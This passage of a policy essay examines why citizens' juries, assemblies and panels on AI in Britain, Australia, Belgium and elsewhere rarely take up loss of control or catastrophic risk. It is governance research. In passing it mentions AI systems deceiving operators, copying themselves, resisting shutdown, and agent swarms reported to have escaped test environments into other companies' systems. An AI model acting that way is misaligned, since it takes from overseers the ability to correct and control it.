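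Other recent deliberations had equally practical remits. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a dialogue, supported by the British government, about the skills people will need. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A Belgian citizens' panel had a broader remit in 2024, but such remits remained unusual.

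### Newer topics

The topics people discussed did change, because the technology had changed. In the ai@cam workshops, participants worried about chatbots taking over mental health care, algorithms that shorten children's attention spans, and AI using more electricity than it saves. The Snohomish residents considered the environmental effects of data centres. Few of these subjects had been prominent in the exercises before ChatGPT, and all are present harms or nearly so.

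Stanford researchers also helped run deliberations on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants in one forum preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but were more open to such uses if there were safeguards for privacy and user control. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes another forum, where people were less comfortable with agents finishing tasks on their own when this was not transparent.

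The second forum concerned how an AI agent should interact with its user and how far it should personalise its services. Agents are relevant to loss of control, since an AI system has to be able to act on its own before it can act against its overseers. But in the forum's setting, "control" means that a customer can stop an assistant from booking the wrong flight, and does not cover whether anyone could stop an agent that had copied itself to another company's computers.

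At the London summit, Stefan Sarkadi, a researcher at King's College London, presented AI-driven deception as an urgent problem and asked how to manage malicious uses while keeping helpful ones. His group concluded that deceptive AI is a tool shaped by human intent, and worried mainly about disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. AI safety researchers also study deception, but they worry most about systems that mislead the people supervising them. The group's answer was reasonable given Sarkadi's question, because "uses" of deception imply a user. The same people might have reached a different conclusion if asked about an AI system that hides its mistakes from its developers.

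Another contributor in London, who had worked in AI regulation, objected that the risks go far beyond bias and privacy. The contributor's examples were mental health and safety, where harm is already happening, so even this attempt to widen the discussion added more present harms.

Dependence on machines developed further than the other older topics. Harris and colleagues found that participants could easily imagine humankind becoming too reliant on AI. One person in Liverpool thought that over several generations people might become "a bit stupider" and start to "devolve". This long-term fear for the whole species resembles passive loss of control, the gradual handing over of decisions to machines. Harris and colleagues report it under personal interactions and screen time, which fits much of what people said about children, but a reader looking for long-term risks could easily miss it there.

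### Recommendations about smaller machines

Recommendations also changed, though it is hard to attribute the change to the events of 2023. The ai@cam participants wanted independent regulators that included members of the public, and laws to limit technology companies' influence over public services. Harris and colleagues describe the aim as "democratic control over AI development". The signatories of the pause letter might have wanted that too, but the participants were concerned that companies would put profit before the quality of schools and hospitals. Demands for stronger oversight were not new either, since the Citizens' Biometrics Council had asked for an independent regulator in 2020.

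In London, several groups drew posters of the future they wanted. Under the heading of human oversight, they proposed "red buttons", real or symbolic, to keep people in charge of self-driving cars and pilotless planes. A red button resembles what AI safety researchers call a shutdown mechanism. In a car it is fairly simple, because the car cannot stop a passenger from pressing it. Shutdown becomes a hard research problem when the system can predict that someone will press the button and act to prevent it. Nobody in the Academy's account raises that possibility.

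The Academy then asked participants to vote by giving each person five stars to place on eight statements. The most popular, with 52 votes, was that AI should support human decisions and not replace them. Statements about reducing inequality and about trustworthy AI followed, with 42 and 36. Academy staff had written all eight from what they heard at the four earlier summits, so the London vote could test whether views from Belfast or Swansea had wider support. However, participants could not vote for concerns first raised in London that day.

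Members had more influence over the results in Snohomish County and French-speaking Switzerland. In Snohomish County, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The Swiss assembly of 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh. They made recommendations on skills, computing infrastructure, health data and oversight, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, and asked the British government for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Unlike a one-day workshop, a standing assembly could later take up subjects that its first remit left out. Whether it took up catastrophic risk would depend on who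 chose its topics.

### Has any mini-public considered loss of control?

No mini-public of 2025 or 2026 appears to have had loss of control, extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) in its remit. This finding is provisional, since an exercise published only in a language other than English could easily have been missed. But people who would probably know of such an exercise write as if there had been none. The political theorist Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* lists precedents for a worldwide deliberation on AI, including forums on harassment in virtual reality and on how chatbots should treat users, and a project to collect principles for a model's behaviour. The essay also mentions human extinction, so Landemore would have had good reason to cite a deliberation about it.

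The nearest example is an "AI Risk Inquiry" by Project Save the World, a peace initiative. Its recommendations, published in Peace Magazine as *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, include labels showing where each online post came from. Members disagreed about open weights, which let anyone download the numbers that make a trained model work. Some favoured them because they would spread control more widely. The group also wanted an informed citizens' assembly to deal with unemployment, environmental damage and deepfakes, so even a group that met to discuss AI risk gave much of its attention to present harms.

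In a discussion in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one participant wanted preventive measures immediately, before AI reached superintelligence. Another complained that even the most knowledgeable people who say "let's stop it" cannot suggest a feasible way to do so. A third liked the idea of putting AI in many people's hands, but pointed out that money was also supposed to belong to everyone and ended up with very few. One would expect these arguments from a citizens' jury on catastrophic risk, but there is no sign that the organisers chose the participants by lot, so the discussion cannot show what a cross-section of the public would conclude.

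The word "assembly" can also be misleading. The Future of Life Institute called its 2026 Pro-Human Assembly in Washington a "historic gathering", which could describe a conference or a rally as well as a mini-public.

The British petition *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, recorded by Parallel Parliament, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within 30 years. It also mentions the loss of millions of jobs, and calls for citizens to decide who develops AI, for what purposes and to what safety standards.

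*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Landemore wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and it appeared in September 2026. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still cannot slow down on their own, because each fears losing to the others, and the American and Chinese governments fear losing to each other.

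Landemore and Tang compare AI development to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and leave the others hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who expects another to leave will take the hare. In the essay, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead for one company or country. If this model is right, companies and countries need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need force. Inspectors could check that every laboratory was keeping to the agreed pace, but a rival government would have little reason to trust inspectors hired by the laboratories. Landemore and Tang therefore also want a credible witness, and propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity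 and is independent of laboratories and governments.

The argument holds only if companies and governments would rather see everyone slow down than win the race. Assurance that the others will slow down won't hold back one that would rather win. The remit matters more for the history of agendas, because members would decide how fast the most powerful AI should develop, a question no exercise since 2023 had covered.

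### Opinion polls in 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans polled were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

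Half of the American voters in a poll reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, also said that AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favoured slowing development but not stopping it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. However, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

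It is harder to measure how much opinion moved during the year. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that popular demand for regulation had surged in recent months, which fits these results. But different firms asked different questions, so the difference between one firm's February figure and another's September figure does not show a trend. Some of the September polls also followed public warnings from the heads of AI companies, so some of the concern they found may have been temporary.

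The polls also don't prove that mini-publics had been suppressing a widespread fear. A respondent can easily say "somewhat concerned" about extinction, while an assembly member who wants a recommendation on it has to persuade the other members to give it time. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, pointed out that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The London group had treated deception the same way. Most of the exercises since 2023 also met before 2026, and several were British, so American polls from that autumn are poor evidence of what their members privately thought.

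Ordinary people had views on catastrophic risk when pollsters asked them. This weakens the argument that remits should be narrower because the subject is too remote for the public. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it. On loss of control, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These two figures are probably somewhat high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

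The voters' off switch and the Londoners' red button are almost the same idea, but the voters were thinking about the most powerful AI systems and the Londoners about cars and planes. In both cases, the organisers had chosen the subject.

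## Why regulators, health services and cities ask about privacy, bias and explanation

Organisers can rarely choose their subject freely, because somebody is usually paying them for help with a decision. When the payer is a public body, the law limits which decisions it can make. A data regulator has to tell companies how to comply with data protection law, a health service has to decide which diagnostic software to buy, and a city has to run its own offices. Each can use the public's advice on those matters and justify spending public money to get it. None of them could act on a jury's advice about human extinction, so their staff have no reason to ask for it.

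On this account, catastrophic risk is left off the agenda when a deliberation is commissioned, before anyone chooses witnesses and without anyone deciding to exclude it. The records of two English citizens' juries from 2019 are detailed enough to trace the process from the wording of a law to published guidance.

### From a legal duty to a jury question

One of the two commissioners was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which at the time enforced the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, sets out the relevant duties. An organisation that lets a computer alone make an important decision about someone must tell that person it has done so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".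 The person can also contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

It is less clear whether the person has a right to an explanation of the particular decision. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help lawyers interpret the GDPR, supports such a right. But van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that recitals are not binding, and that legislators removed the right from the binding articles. It was therefore unclear how much companies had to explain, and they looked to the ICO for advice.

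In October 2017 an independent review recommended that the ICO and the Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and in April 2018 the government gave them the job of writing guidance. So the subject and the use of the answer were already fixed when the organisers wrote a question for the juries. They asked, "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?"

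The other commissioner was a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was studying what people think of AI in health care. The jurors' four scenarios reflect both commissioners' interests, since only two were about health care.

The ICO was writing guidance on how to explain decisions such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. If every juror had decided that machines escaping human control was the greatest danger, the ICO could have recorded this, but it would not have fitted into the guidance. Even the "high risk" that obliges an organisation to carry out a formal assessment under the GDPR is a risk to the individuals whose data it uses.

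### Accuracy against explanation

The two 18-member juries each met for five days, in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019 and in Manchester the following week. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a British social enterprise, designed them with the Jefferson Center, an American organisation whose founder invented the citizens' jury. Van der Veer and colleagues report that 451 people answered advertisements and that the organisers chose 36, most of whom had applied through a job website, to roughly match the population and its views on automated decisions. The Jefferson Center nevertheless describes the recruitment as random selection. Each juror received £500. The jurors were therefore less typical of the public than people drawn by lot would have been, but this hardly explains what they discussed.

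Four witnesses spoke on the first two days. One introduced the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield for putting explanation first. Three independent reviewers checked the scenarios, briefs and presentations for bias towards either side, but this comparison gave them no reason to notice if a third concern was missing.

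Jurors then considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. For each, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time, and anyone could trace all of its reasoning. System B was right 85% of the time, and people could tell which factors mattered but not how. System C was right 95% of the time but gave no explanation, because it used deep learning, a form of machine learning whose workings are too complex for people to follow.

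| Scenario | Votes for A (easiest to explain) | Votes for B | Votes for C (most often right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors wanted a fast, correct answer and thought that reasons could come later. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. They argued most passionately about the offenders. Many doubted that a computer could make such a judgement without human involvement, and they wanted offenders to have an explanation they could learn from. The two juries differed on job applications, although they had heard the same evidence. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while Manchester split evenly between the three systems. This difference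 is a reason to treat the exact figures from any single jury with some caution.

Catastrophic risk did come up. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary by a health data research centre in Manchester, jurors at first felt that AI was putting people out of work, that hackers could attack it and that "the robots might take over". They set these worries aside after realising that AI was already helping to decide who gets a loan and to match people on dating apps. But the fact that AI is already familiar does little to answer the fear about robots, because it doesn't show whether people could control far more capable machines.

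The organisers may have seen no need for a better answer. The Jefferson Center, whose staff facilitated both juries, begins its account by contrasting the rogue cyborgs and evil computers of popular culture with everyday uses of AI such as email filters and music recommendations. Its staff probably regarded the fear as a misunderstanding, as the RSA's staff had a year earlier. Their view may have helped keep the discussion short, although the commissioners had already left the subject out of their question.

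Explanation also has some bearing on loss of control, because people who cannot tell why a system acts as it does will find it harder to notice when it goes wrong. HeRC raises this point in its summary, asking what happens if AI that nobody can explain starts to fail, and whether anyone would know. The jurors had little chance to pursue it, since they had to accept the 95% figure.

The ICO later acknowledged that it had arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about robustness, which is how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. It also accepted that people may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, because even very accurate systems can be explained. It had wanted to keep matters simple and to learn what people thought of accurate but opaque systems, which were then rare. The organisers probably left out robustness because they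 needed jurors to choose between clear alternatives. The limits of the ICO's powers cannot explain the omission, since robustness fell well within its subject.

### How the ICO used the answers

In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute presented the juries' findings at three round tables. Of the 57 people who attended, 43 came from private companies. Most attendees thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. In May, jurors and policymakers met to discuss the findings.

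The interim report followed in June. None of the 36 jurors had concluded that people should receive an explanation in every context, and the ICO made context one of the three principles of its planned guidance, along with transparency and accountability. Van der Veer and colleagues confirm that the juries informed the guidance that the ICO and the Turing Institute issued. It is hard to measure how much the juries added, because people at the round tables had also stressed context.

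Two ICO employees, Alex Hubbard and Carl Wiper, helped develop the idea for the juries and co-authored the journal article. Wiper also chaired one of the round tables. The ICO, which needed the answer, was therefore involved from the framing of the question to the writing of the guidance. This helps explain why the juries had some influence and why their subject was so narrow.

### A health jury without a pending decision

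An Australian jury produced a similar agenda, although no regulator was waiting for its advice. A national medical research council paid for it, and academics ran it. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 people considered in which circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

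Recruitment was much closer to a lottery than in England. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for mini-publics, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people replied, and an algorithm drew from them a jury balanced by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Carter and colleagues accept that the jurors were probably more civic-minded than most Australians.

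The jury lasted 18 days, the last three in Sydney and the rest online. Jurors read a handbook, studied four cases and watched four short videos by experts on how AI works in health care, how doctors screen for and diagnose disease, the benefits of AI, and its risks. All four experts also co-wrote the published study. They reviewed drafts of one another's videos and answered the jurors' questions, first online and then in person.

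The jurors wrote 15 recommendations, each of which needed the support of at least 24 of them. Carter and colleagues list ten categories:

- an overarching charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent body
- the balance of benefits and harms
- fairness and bias
- patients' rights and choice
- clinical governance and training
- technical governance and standards
- data governance and use
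- open-source software
- evaluation and assessment
- education and communication

Some of the jurors' concerns were larger than a single wrong diagnosis. They worried that clinicians would lose skills and defer to machines, and that health systems would become more fragile. They also wanted the charter to cover national security and sovereignty. Although they had heard evidence about diagnosis, they made most of their recommendations about AI in health care generally. Jurors can evidently go beyond their remit, but these went only as far as the rest of health care, even though they were meeting in the same weeks of March 2023 that the Future of Life Institute published its open letter about losing control of civilisation.

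The setting also affected what some proposals meant. Jurors wanted health services to consider free, open-source software because it would be transparent and the public could own it. Some people object to releasing the most powerful AI models openly because developers cannot take back a dangerous model once others have copied it. That objection hardly applies to a program that reads scans, so the jurors had little reason to think of it.

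The Australian case suggests that the original explanation puts too much weight on law. The researchers had no statutory duty and no guidance to write, but their health research grant and medical expertise narrowed the agenda in much the same way.

### Cities and the services they run

Local governments have even less power over the development of AI. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) mention in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that the technology office of Washington, D.C. used the online platform Deliberation.io for public discussion in 2025. Such an office can change which systems the city's departments use, but not which models OpenAI or Google trains. The Snohomish County assembly had a similarly local remit.

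Some remits are narrower still. In autumn 2025 DARE UK, a British programme for research using sensitive data, asked 22 people in Birmingham about AI trained on such data (DARE UK, *A pilot public dialogue*). In the same year Nesta, a British innovation charity, held 36 workshops with 281 people about just two products, Magic Notes and Consult. Magic Notes reduces paperwork for social workers, most of whom work for local councils. A government team built Consult to analyse responses to public consultations.

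Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* gives the results for Consult. In 18 small groups, 144 people learned about the tool and weighed its benefits against its risks. Nesta then produced a label summarising their confidence, similar to the energy rating on a refrigerator. An official choosing software could use such a label immediately. Nobody could expect a discussion of note-taking software to produce a recommendation about extinction, so it would be unfair to accuse Nesta of suppressing one.

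### Would a body responsible for frontier AI ask?

If a commissioner's responsibilities determine what it asks the public, then a body responsible for the most advanced AI should ask about catastrophic risk. Britain has had such a body since November 2023, when the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made loss of control one of the institute's four priorities for testing. Staff would look for signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene. The paper also suggested that the institute might build platforms through which people could contribute to risk assessment.

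The UK AI Security Institute is not known to have commissioned a mini-public, although a small or unpublished one may exist. It has funded outside research on how society can withstand AI risks. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, with grants of up to £200,000 each. Judging by their titles, none is a public deliberation. They cover subjects such as AI agents, disinformation, privacy and safety at work.

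A lack of experience or money does not seem to be the obstacle. DSIT already funds a standing programme of public dialogues on science and technology, which has existed since 2004 (Weeks, 2026, in *Sciencewise*). The institute's forerunner also arranged secondments for two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that had worked with Taiwan's digital ministry on online forums about AI. According to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan*, those forums let people comment on many issues, including the uses and ethics of AI, as one might expect from a ministry responsible for all digital policy.

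DSIT supported the public dialogue on AI skills that Seaman and colleagues reported. Work on that project began in November 2023, the month DSIT published its paper on the institute. The department was therefore responsible for policy on both skills and loss of control, and it held a dialogue on skills, so on a simple reading the prediction fails.

One defence of the explanation is that a body can study a subject without making decisions about it. The institute studies loss of control, but DSIT made clear that it is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Members of the public can add little to a technical test of whether a model deceives people. They could help decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable, but nobody has given the institute that decision. This defence is consistent with the ICO's juries, where the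 guidance the ICO had to write shaped the question. It also makes the explanation harder to disprove, because few public bodies decide whether a company may release a frontier model. A regulator with the power to block a release would provide a fairer test.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that funds ambitious science, has come closer than any other British body to the predicted deliberation. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to verify mathematically that critical systems behave as specified. Suppose AI manages an electricity grid. Engineers might prove that the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million per year, but the proof would not settle whether that risk is acceptable. ARIA (2024) therefore invited researchers to develop ways for diverse groups to "collectively deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds for AI".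 It allocated £3.4 million to this part of the programme and chose six teams, whose work includes procedures for deliberation.

The teams have to work out how such a discussion could take place, and its "stakeholders" might include grid operators as well as ordinary citizens. Still, an agency concerned with the safety of advanced AI did ask about acceptable risk, as the explanation predicts. The agency has no regulatory powers, which is further evidence that a body's mission matters more than its legal authority.

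AI companies have more direct control over frontier models than any of these agencies. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, asked 746 people to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. The participants deliberated with or through AI agents, not with one another. In another experiment, agents drafted rules for "swarms" of AI agents, a topic the researchers chose partly because real swarms had escaped from test environments and got into other companies' systems. This topic is close to loss of control, but the agents represented simulated people. Both experiments tested a method of consultation, and neither was a mini-public.

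### Influence and the question nobody asks

Convenors have a good defence of their narrow remits, because jurors give up days of their time and deserve some prospect that their advice will matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes doubts about whether governments are able or willing to consider the results of public participation seriously and build them into policy. A body with a decision to make is more likely to use the results, which is also why the Stanford team built its poll around Colorado's law. The ICO, for example, turned its juries' main finding into a draft principle within about three months.

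The Australian jury's main proposal, a charter with an independent decision-making body, would be harder to put into practice. Carter and colleagues call it more ambitious than a code of conduct and say that it would require an operational plan and supportive policy. A government would have to decide to adopt it. A narrow question also gives jurors time to understand the subject. The English jurors spent five days on a single trade-off, whereas a jury asked about AI as a whole might hear half an hour on each of a dozen topics.

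This argument justifies each exercise separately, but not all of them together. If data regulators ask about data, health researchers about diagnosis and cities about their own services, no public body asks how much catastrophic risk society should accept. Officials who later read the reports will find almost nothing about that risk and may conclude that the public is not interested in it.

The independent assembly that Landemore proposes could fill the gap, because a regulator's duties would not limit its remit. But no regulator would be waiting for its advice. Unless companies and governments agreed in advance to respond, the assembly could easily have less effect than the 36 people in Coventry and Manchester had on the ICO's guidance.

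A government department with broad responsibilities could ask the wider question without a new institution. DSIT oversees AI policy, houses an institute that studies loss of control and pays for a public dialogue programme, so a lack of authority does not explain why it consulted people about skills but not about loss of control.

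## How governments and AI companies shape the agendas they pay for

A commissioner's economic interests may explain a deliberation's agenda when its legal powers do not. A government that wants an AI industry, or a company that sells chatbots, needs to know which uses of AI people will accept and what would make them trust it. Neither has much reason to ask whether anyone should build more powerful systems, because it would be awkward if participants said no. Participants will therefore talk mostly about how to develop and use AI. This leaves out catastrophic risk and the deeper criticism of present harms, such as the argument that some uses of AI should not exist.

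If ethics-minded organisers are keeping catastrophic risk off the agenda, as some charge, they would presumably still invite the technology's fiercest critics, whereas a commissioner with an economic stake would prefer to exclude those critics too. A Belgian citizens' panel is a good test of the two explanations, because two researchers watched it from beginning to end and the organisers published a long account of it.

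### A panel on Europe's AI

In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet. Its foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI and hired Missions Publiques, a consultancy that runs such exercises across Europe, along with two Belgian firms. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) describes in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* how organisers wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen addresses and drew 60 people from the 1,170 positive replies. They sent half of the invitations to people in poorer circumstances, who are less likely to volunteer, and aimed for a third of the members to be aged 16 to 25. Each member received €320.

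The presidency had an economic aim. It wanted industry to adopt technologies such as AI so that the EU would be more competitive and less dependent on other powers. It asked the panel three questions:

- How do members see the future development of AI in Europe?
- Which dangers and benefits could AI bring for people in general?
- Where should politicians and private organisations in Europe concentrate their efforts during the coming five years?

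The panel met for three weekends between February and April. On the first day, members watched demonstrations of 15 applications of AI in fields including health care, defence, job placement and the media. The organisers gave no introductory lecture, because they thought it would impose a framework on the discussion. Instead, they asked members what they thought and felt about AI. Experts answered members' questions the next day. Members then chose their own themes: climate, health, the EU's position in the world, European autonomy, democracy and the media, work, education, and defence and security. In March they discussed what was desirable and undesirable under each theme, and in April experts commented on their drafts before the final vote.

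Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* stresses that members wrote a "citizen vision" rather than a list of recommendations. The organisers feared that technical recommendations would soon be out of date, but a vision is also easier for a government to praise without acting on it.

Members had a good deal of freedom compared with participants in similar exercises. The second question asked about risks, and they could answer the first by saying that Europe should not develop more powerful AI. But the first question suggested that development would continue, and the third covered only the next five years, no longer than the horizons of the Royal Society and the Montreal organisers.

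### The nine messages

The panel's nine messages covered work, learning to deal with AI, the economic system and power, scientific research, the environment, deepfakes, the EU's position in the world, global agreements, and human involvement in decisions. Three of them come closest to addressing catastrophic risk.

In its message on global agreements, the Belgian panel pointed out that countries have made agreements on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines, but have no global agreement on AI. One member, Jonny, also compared AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom in the poem that opens the panel's text. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had used nuclear war to show how large the danger was, while the panel used nuclear agreements mainly to show that countries can cooperate. The panel named three areas for agreement: ethics, including basic rules for AI in armed conflict;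 the climate impact of AI; and social justice, so that nobody is left behind. It did not propose limits on how capable AI systems may become.

The Belgians also worried that global agreements might slow AI development in Europe to the advantage of other powers. Landemore and Tang describe this fear in their stag hunt, where nobody wants to be the only one to hold back. The Belgians therefore asked for a balance between promoting European values and keeping up a rapid pace.

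Members insisted that humans must remain ultimately responsible in war, even when machines operate in the field, but they could accept a machine's decision if humans had been involved at the input stage and controlled the data it used. That is a weaker demand than the Montreal Declaration's principle that only human beings should decide to kill. Some of their reasoning was optimistic, since they thought a machine without emotions might even choose to stay out of a conflict.

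The message on economic power warns that a few mostly non-European companies decide the direction of AI development, and that their monopolies could endanger democracy. Members felt they had not finished discussing this and asked for a separate panel on it. Their preferred remedy was to help several European companies grow, which would spread power more widely but also add competitors to the race that worries many AI safety researchers.

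Members became more positive about AI over the three weekends. On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the panel warned of unemployment and lost pay in its first message. The organisers present these figures as proof that citizens' panels transform people. But they compared members only with their own earlier answers, so the figures cannot show whether discussion, the demonstrations or the choice of speakers changed members' minds.

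### The "citizenwashing" argument

Petit and Oleart (2026) give a much less flattering account in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They attended all three weekends, interviewed organisers and talked with members. They use "citizenwashing" to describe an authority creating the illusion of acting for a representative group of people with no serious intention of using what those people say.

They argue that large technology companies lobbied heavily over the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, and that the panel's framing, speakers and procedures then steered members towards messages that fitted existing policy. In their view, this let governments present a policy that suited those companies as something ordinary citizens wanted.

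Petit and Oleart first identify steering in the panel's purpose. The organisers treated the development of AI as inevitable, so contesting it was out of scope, and they stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In its summary of the results, the Belgian foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) also lists among the panel's demands that the EU must not lag behind China, the United States and Russia.

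The choice of speakers narrowed the discussion further. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and most of them described what AI could do well. Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical groups working on data rights or digital justice, although such groups were arguing at the time that the AI Act protected human rights too weakly. The panel also did not discuss the badly treated workers, mostly in poorer countries, whose labour goes into AI systems. The organisers' list of speakers and advisers includes two Microsoft employees, and a third sat on the seven-member oversight committee. AGE Platform Europe, a civil society network of older people's organisations, did join the closing event in May, but members had already approved their messages by then.

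Petit and Oleart also saw a moderator cut off a member's question after a talk on AI and defence. The member had observed that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The moderator turned to somebody else, though the expert later addressed the point briefly.

Petit and Oleart's most serious finding is that the organisers changed the selection of speakers for the last weekend because members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions. The organisers told them that the change was meant to "re-balance" this. Organisers may legitimately change speakers to keep the evidence balanced, but according to Petit and Oleart, no expert had attacked AI head-on. If so, the criticism came from the members, and the organisers were correcting the members' opinions rather than an imbalance in the evidence. Bachrach and Baratz would recognise this as agenda power,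 because the members had a grievance and the organisers changed the procedure in response.

Members encountered catastrophic risk mainly through fiction. The organisers gave them a list of books, films and television series that included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills crew members who plan to disconnect it, and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. The list also included *The Coming Wave*, by a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Petit and Oleart object that this mixture of corporate writing and dystopia made members' picture of AI more abstract. They wanted more on power, labour and rights, so a panel that met their criticisms might still have had no witness on loss of control.

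They found a similar pattern in the European Commission's 2023 panel on "virtual worlds", such as the metaverse. Missions Publiques helped to run it too, after lobbying the Commission for a panel on technology, so convenors can also have a stake in what gets commissioned. The Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left little room to ask whether anyone needed them. The organisers showed a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without a critical view. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

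### How far the observations support the argument

Petit and Oleart interpreted events using field notes, conversations and documents, and another observer might have read the same events differently. They could follow only the French-speaking groups, although most members spoke Dutch, and relied on translated plenary sessions for much of the rest. They also write as critics of panels that separate citizens from parties, unions and campaigners. They questioned each other's interpretations, but their shared outlook limited that check. Their account and the Belgian Presidency's disagree even about a test of AI transcription, which Petit and Oleart call unsuccessful, while the Presidency reports excellent results with professional microphones and unreliable ones with laptops.

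The panel's messages are also more critical than one would expect from the citizenwashing argument. Petit and Oleart write that members gave little attention to ethical, social and environmental implications. Yet one of the nine messages is about AI's use of energy, water and materials, and members use it to propose financial penalties for AI that fails an assessment of its value to society. Elsewhere they suggest a universal basic income and want the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems after misuse. They also challenge the new AI Act by asking the EU to treat deepfakes as high-risk. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledges a distance between citizens' concerns and the Act in its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*.

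Two cases offer some evidence that critical speakers make a difference. In the Belgian case, Petit and Oleart note that experts were mostly positive about AI, except on deepfakes. Deepfakes were also the issue on which members departed most clearly from official policy, though they might have disliked deepfakes anyway. In the jury run by Kennedy and colleagues, a risk that a speaker had emphasised also appeared in the final demands.

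There is therefore fairly good evidence that organisers steered the panel towards a favourable view of AI, but weaker evidence that they got the results they wanted. On catastrophic risk, Petit and Oleart do not report that anyone tried to raise loss of control and was stopped. Members may have cared more about the themes they chose. It is also doubtful that the messages could have influenced policy much. The presidency hoped they would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, but leaders adopted it about a month after the panel presented its results.

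### Meta asks about chatbots

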